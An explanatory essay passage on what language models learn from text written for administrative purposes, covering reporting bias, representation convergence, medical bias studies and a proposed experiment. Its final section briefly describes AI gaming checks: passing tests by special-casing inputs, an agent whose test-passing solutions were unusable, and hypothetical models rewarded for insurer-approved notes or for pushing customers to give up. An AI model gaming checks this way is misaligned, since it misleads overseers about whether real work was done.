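Programmers leave more written traces of their search for a solution than mathematicians do. The Comma mix includes 61 billion tokens of discussion from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, compared with 130 billion tokens of code. In these discussions, people report bugs, propose changes and argue about them. Kandpal and colleagues used each comment as it was first posted, so later edits did not remove early mistakes. The discussions still leave out work that nobody wrote down, such as an hour spent trying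 fixes before asking for help.

### How the answer differs by domain

The table applies the test to each kind of text and lists the main thing a reader could not learn from it.

| Kind of text | Administrative? | What is mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings | Yes | Whatever the accounting rules and managers leave out |
| Patents | Yes | Whether the invention works and whether anyone uses it |
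| Court filings | Yes | The other side's account |
| Clinical notes | Partly | Which statements are new observations |
| Research papers | Partly | Studies and methods that failed |
| Court opinions | Mostly not | Disputes that settled |
| Laws and regulations | No | Whether people obey them |
| Proofs and programs | No | The search that produced them |
| Most web pages | No | Whatever the writer found dull or unflattering |

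Company filings, patents and court filings make up 84% of KL3M, so a model trained on it would learn mostly from administrative text. In the Comma mix, patents are the only large source clearly written for filing or reporting, and they make up 4%. If the web pages in the Olmo 3 mix resemble those that Wettig and colleagues classified, legal notices make up about 0.5% of the whole mix. Patents and filings among the web pages add an unknown amount. Research papers, which are only partly administrative, make up at least 14% of the Olmo 3 mix.

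These averages can hide large differences between subjects. Thousands of bloggers describe how they bake bread, but few people outside a chemical company write about how it makes a new catalyst. Patents could be a tiny share of a corpus and still supply most of its information about that catalyst.

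## What language models learn from text about an activity

Engineers who run a chemical plant learn things about a catalyst that its patents leave out, such as how often it clogs. A language model trained mostly on the patents might describe the catalyst fluently but give poor advice about running the plant. Some people expect this because they think a model learns how an activity gets written up rather than the activity itself. Others think a model trained to predict enough varied text must also learn about the activity, because the activity helps determine what people write.

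### Things people rarely write down

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" raised the count for breathing to only 1.9 million. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time".

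Their figures for crashes show how large the distortion can be. The corpus had about 7,300 mentions of plane crashes for each plane crash in the United States in 2006, but fewer than three mentions for each motorcycle crash and fewer than one for each car crash. Yet per mile traveled, planes crashed far less often than cars or motorcycles.

Gordon and Van Durme explain reporting bias by how people communicate. Writers leave out what readers already know and choose subjects that will interest them. They do this without any payment or rule, so the bias affects diaries as much as insurance claims. Official records sometimes correct it. For example, a death register lists every death, while a newspaper picks out the murders.

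Text also contains evidence of what people leave unsaid. Few writers state that people have two legs, but "both my legs hurt" implies it. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. A model could learn a lot of common sense from such sentences without ever seeing it stated directly.

### Tests on language models

Shwartz and Choi tested three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020). They had the models complete phrases such as "The person is" and compared each verb's score with how often people do that action in a lifetime. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, raw counts of web phrases came closest at 2.94, followed by RoBERTa at 3.08 and BERT and GPT-2 at 3.77 each. The models did better than the counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but overstated how often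 rare ones happen.

The errors also varied with the training text. BERT overestimated how often people die, perhaps because its training text included Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people. RoBERTa, which learned from web text, overestimated the frequency of newsworthy events such as murders and arrests.

This test is somewhat unfair to the models, because "breathing" is a poor prediction of what a writer will say after "The person is". *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the general point that the probability of a sentence matches the probability of the event it describes only if the training text consists entirely of accurate reports, with each kind of event reported in proportion to how often it happens. A model could therefore have learned that breathing is common and still give it a low score.

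Results are better when models are asked about the facts directly. Smaller models had repeatedly exaggerated the reporting bias in text about color, where "green banana" can be more common than "yellow banana". In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colors of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some of the bias caused by which words appear near each other. Larger models evidently do better when the missing fact is simple and the text contains other clues to it.

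Models can also learn an unstated fact and fail to use it. For example, if someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, the short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models problems in which irrelevant details, such as numbers, distracted from an unstated requirement. All the models were substantially vulnerable, and errors were more common in problems with more distracting numbers. When the researchers removed the original framing from some of the failed problems, the models could often supply the missing common sense, so these failures are poor evidence that text lacks the knowledge.

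Descriptions of people are a harder case, because what writers choose to mention reflects social assumptions. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, began by examining 20 billion words of online news, in which "woman" followed "Black" more than three times as often as "white", although the United States has several times as many white women. Across all the groups they studied, larger groups tended to be mentioned more often (a rank correlation of 0.67), but the number of mentions was far from proportional to population share.

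They then inserted descriptions of race, sexuality or disability into 28,500 ordinary sentences to measure how each description affected a model's predictions. In case studies of race and sexuality with six models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they found a bias similar to the one in the news. Mentions of race or sexuality fit the models' predictions better in sentences about women, especially Asian women. This pattern is accurate for generating realistic news articles, but it misleads anyone who treats the model's descriptions as a sample of the population.

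### What image captions leave out

Captions offer a cleaner test than ordinary text because researchers can compare them with the picture to see what the writer left out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The researchers expected captions to leave out where objects are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. Someone who photographs a cat beside a dog is likely to write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat to the left of a dog, and no parrots".

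They estimated how often training captions included these four kinds of information, then tested models with multiple-choice and counting questions that people answered perfectly.

| | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenCLIP's training captions | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Score, small OpenCLIP | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| Score, large OpenCLIP | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
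| Share of Molmo's training text | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Score, Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Score, OpenAI's o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it tended to ignore the word "not". Given a picture of a brown dog, it would favor the caption "a dog that is not brown".

To measure the effect of scale, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in model size and amount of training, with up to two billion captioned images. More computing improved counting, but barely helped with negation and did not help with position or time. They conclude that scale alone cannot overcome reporting bias, because people tend to leave out the same things however many captions a developer collects.

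The evidence for this is stronger for OpenCLIP than for models in general. The newest models in the study date from 2024, and o1 already answered nearly all the questions about position and time. OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that success came from scale and how much from better captions. The share of relevant captions also does not explain every score. Molmo's training text contained barely more information about time than OpenCLIP's, but Molmo scored 80.5% while the large OpenCLIP scored 59%. Molmo's developers built it on an existing language model, which may have supplied the missing knowledge from ordinary text.

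In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues came closer to isolating the recording process. They gave people the same 100 photographs with different captioning instructions, then counted the captions that contained each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From COCO, a standard caption dataset | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| From PixMo, part of Molmo's training data | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
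| Written to request all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

In the terms used for administrative records, X stayed the same and P changed. People could describe what was absent or what might happen next, but mostly did so only when instructed to. When asked for longer captions, they wrote more about what they usually mentioned and little about what they usually left out.

The difference in text can carry over to a model. LLaVA-1.5's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4% after further training on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. It rose to 50.7% when the model was trained on the same number of examples but only 6.9% involved counting. The gain is small, but the model received little extra training.

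### The argument that text reveals the world

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that a model can predict the next token well only if it grasps "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor. A model needs more than memorized phrases to predict a new answer accurately, because it has to predict how the professor will understand the question and what she will conclude from her knowledge of physics.

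This is persuasive for the professor, whose answer depends mainly on physics. For an insurance claim, however, the reality that led to the code includes the patient's kidneys, the coding manual and the extra payment. R = f(X, P, I) implies that a perfect predictor of R has to capture the combined effect of all three, but the model may not be able to separate them or describe the kidneys accurately when asked. Sutskever could be right about claims data even if the model learned mostly about billing.

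Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a more precise argument. They propose that as models grow and learn to do more tasks, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. A model represents each input as a list of numbers, and similar inputs get similar lists. In an idealized world, Huh and colleagues show that a certain kind of training makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

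log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a and b) is how often the two occur close together. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and every picture or description belongs to exactly one event, these probabilities are the same for images, text and the events themselves. A text model and an image model would then learn the same similarities, and both would be correct.

Administrative records break the one-to-one assumption, but not every omission distorts how closely two conditions appear to be linked. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, 10% have a kidney injury and 2% have both. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.02 / (0.10 × 0.10) = 2. If doctors fail to record half of the kidney injuries, both in patients with pneumonia and in those without it, the ratio is 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.05), which is still 2. Now suppose a payment rule leads them to record every kidney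 injury in patients with pneumonia but only a quarter of the others. They record injuries in 4% of patients, and the ratio becomes 0.02 / (0.10 × 0.04) = 5. A model trained on these records would learn that the two conditions are much more closely linked than they are.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires one-to-one observations. They also expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them. This would improve on BERT's treatment of dying, but a model that reproduced the ratio of 5 exactly would still misrepresent the patients.

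### How much models converge

To test their hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten most similar captions according to a language model and the ten most similar images according to a vision model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared items out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. More detailed captions increased the overlap, as expected from their argument.

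*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement between vision and language models was mostly about broad categories. With only 1,024 images to choose from, both models might match a picture of a car with the same few cars because nothing closer is available. With 15 million, the vision model can pick cars seen from the same angle, while the language model picks captions about the same make. For one pair of models, the overlap among the ten closest items fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of two vision models or two language models did not show this drop.

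A larger collection makes the test stricter, so the fall does not mean the models stopped agreeing about cars. When the researchers compared the closest 1% of items instead of the closest ten, agreement stayed stable. But agreement that something was a repair is not much help to someone who needs a model to learn how that particular repair went.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between better language models and closer agreement weakens for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the link persists if the captions are clean and informative, although text and image models still agree much less than models of the same kind do. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the broad hypothesis is that the match is complete, but the evidence for it is overlap between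 close neighbors, a much weaker condition.

Captions themselves also lower the scores. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) separates what different captions of a scene have in common from the details specific to one caption, and finds that correcting for those details changes which models seem to agree best with images. The correction accounts for the quirks of individual writers, but not for something every writer leaves out, because that omission is part of what the captions have in common.

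Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy if they could have learned the same mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures do not establish that models represent reality, and warns against mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. Two models trained on claims from different insurers could agree perfectly about which patients have kidney disease because both insurers follow the same payment rule.

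### When distortions cancel

A language model is most likely to learn about the world from text when many people with different motives describe the same event. Suppose a repair takes 10 hours. The mechanic, who is paid by the hour, writes 13. His manager, who wants to look efficient, writes 8. The annoyed customer complains that it took 12, and an apprentice who wants to seem skilled says 7. All four are wrong, but their errors cancel out, so the average is 10.

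Suppose head office has to approve any repair longer than 8 hours, and nobody likes asking. Four mechanics each finish a 10-hour repair and report 8, 8, 7.5 and 8 hours. The average is 7.9, and another thousand reports made under the same rule would not bring it closer to 10.

Each account can be written as

account = truth + shared distortion + individual error

If the errors in individual accounts are independent and average zero, averaging the accounts divides the typical error by the square root of the number of accounts. When a typical account is off by 3 hours, the average of 100 accounts is typically off by 0.3 hours. Averaging doesn't reduce a shared distortion, so if every account is 2 hours too low, the average is too. Different motives help only if they push the errors in opposite directions. If the mechanic, the manager and the customer all had reasons to exaggerate, their average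 would be too high.

A language model can learn that mechanics report longer repairs than managers do and predict each group's reports accordingly, rather than simply averaging what people write. But if managers report 8 hours for a repair and mechanics report 13, the model can't determine from those reports alone how long the repair took. Either group could be reporting honestly, or neither. The same limit applies to medical records without an outside measurement.

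Language models have an advantage over models trained only on claims or accounts because their training text also describes how records are kept. A mechanic may complain on a forum that every job gets logged as eight hours, and researchers publish papers about upcoding. A few such documents could allow a model to correct thousands of reports, but only if someone has written about the rule and the model applies that knowledge when it is relevant. The car wash problems suggest that it may not apply it.

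Writers share a reporting bias because almost everyone leaves out the obvious. To test whether more varied writers would help, Kamath and colleagues examined a version of OpenCLIP trained partly on captions translated from other languages. It scored lower than the English-only version of the same size on position (27.4% versus 30.6%) and counting (23.3% versus 43.4%). It scored higher only on negation (15.5% versus 11.5%), where it was still worse than guessing. This is only one pair of models, but the result fits the idea that people omit much the same things in every language.

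### Evidence from medicine, law and work

Some of the most direct comparisons between text, models and reality come from medicine. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on the Pile, a mixed corpus of web text, papers and court opinions. They counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for each sex and ethnic group, then measured the probability the models assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". For 15 of the diseases, they could also compare the models' results with official US figures.

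The models' rankings of the groups had almost no correlation with the official rankings at any model size. They usually matched the counts from the Pile better, especially for sex, but far from perfectly. For ethnicity, the top-ranked group often differed between the models and the text. Larger models matched the text less closely for sex but were no closer to the real figures. More recent models, including Llama 3, did little better, and extra training on medical text did not correct the rankings.

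The comparison has a flaw that weakens what looks like strong evidence that models learn what people write. The official figures give the share of each group that has the disease. The test sentences are about who most patients are, which also depends on the size of each group. Most Americans with a common disease may be White even if Indigenous people have it at a higher rate, so a model could complete the sentence correctly and still get a poor score. The results for sex are more convincing because there are about as many men as women.

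*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) found that models trained on 89 billion tokens of healthcare text had different biases in prescribing opioids from models trained on general web text. For example, the healthcare-trained models prescribed too many opioids to some ethnic groups and too few to elderly people. The choice of corpus evidently affects models' medical decisions, but these corpora differ in subject as well as purpose. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) warns that training on hospital records can make a model treat the effects of documentation and billing as signs of illness, which is plausible given the results for Delphi-2M.

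A legal version of this test would cover disputes that never reach a judge, such as those that end when the landlord returns the tenant's deposit. A model trained on judicial opinions could predict judgments well and still give tenants bad advice about whether to ask for their deposits back. Researchers would need settlement data to check this.

The written procedure for a job often differs from how people do it. Unions sometimes exploit this in a "work-to-rule", in which staff follow every written instruction exactly and output falls. A model trained on the manuals would describe a slower workplace than the real one, unless its training text also included the shortcuts staff take.

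None of this research isolates the effect of administrative text. The studies of reporting bias cover what people leave out when writing for any purpose, and the medical comparisons don't separate the effect of a text's purpose from the effects of its subject, its source and the model's design.

### An experiment that would isolate purpose

Researchers would need two sets of text about the same events that differ only in why people wrote them. They could build a machine that no existing model had learned about and have pairs of mechanics repair it 5,000 times. Sensors would record how long each step took, which parts failed and whether the machine worked afterward. After each repair, the researchers would toss a coin to decide which mechanic wrote a report to get paid for the job and which wrote a note to help the next shift. Head office would have to approve payment for any repair that took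 over 8 hours.

At 300 words each, the 5,000 reports would come to 1.5 million words, far too few to train a language model from scratch. The researchers would instead take two copies of an existing model and continue training one on the reports and the other on an equal amount of text from the notes. They would then describe the starting condition of 1,000 new machines, ask both models how long each repair would take and which part caused the fault, and check the predictions against the sensor data. As a second test, they would have both models predict the next payment reports.

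If the model trained on reports were better at predicting reports but worse at predicting repairs, it would have learned record-keeping at the expense of the activity. Training copies on a tenth or half of the text would show whether the gap closes as the amount of text grows. Training another copy on nine parts reports and one part notes would test whether a few accounts written for a different purpose are enough to correct for the reports.

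The researchers could also raise the approval limit from 8 hours to 12 for half of the mechanics, chosen at random, without changing the machines. If a model trained on those mechanics' reports predicted longer repairs than one trained on the others', the change in the payment rule would be the cause. The result might not carry over to medicine or law, where records follow different rules and have different readers. But the captioning study by Kamath and colleagues changed the instructions while keeping the photographs the same, which suggests that the basic design is practical.

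### Training on checked outcomes

Developers no longer rely on text alone. In reinforcement learning with checked answers, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training had raised a model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The checker had the right answers, so the model could improve without new text explaining how to solve the problems.

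Checking a program involves the activity itself, because a test runs the code and records what it does. Checking also supplies many attempts labeled as failures, which are mostly missing from finished programs and proofs. A model can learn from these attempts which approaches don't work, even if no programmer ever wrote that down.

A check covers only what it measures. Passing 20 tests shows only that a program works on those 20 inputs, and a model can sometimes pass by handling them as special cases. In August 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined an agent's work on 18 real software tasks. The agent passed the project's own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged that none of its solutions was ready to use, partly because they lacked documentation or tests of their own. A proof checker is stricter because it verifies every step, but someone still has to confirm that the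 formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

In many other fields, the easiest outcome to check is an administrative record. If a developer rewarded a model for writing hospital notes that lead insurers to pay, training would favor whatever wording insurers accept, whether or not it describes the patient. Checking the notes against later blood tests would add some evidence about the illness.

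Customer service records can count a complaint as closed even though nobody solved it. Suppose a company closes a complaint automatically if the customer does not reply within three days. Of 100 complaints, the company solves 60, closes 25 because the customers gave up, and leaves 15 open. The records show 85 closed complaints. A model rewarded for closing complaints can improve its score by solving more of them or by making customers give up sooner. To reward only the solutions, the company would have to ask customers, including those who stopped replying, whether their problem was fixed.
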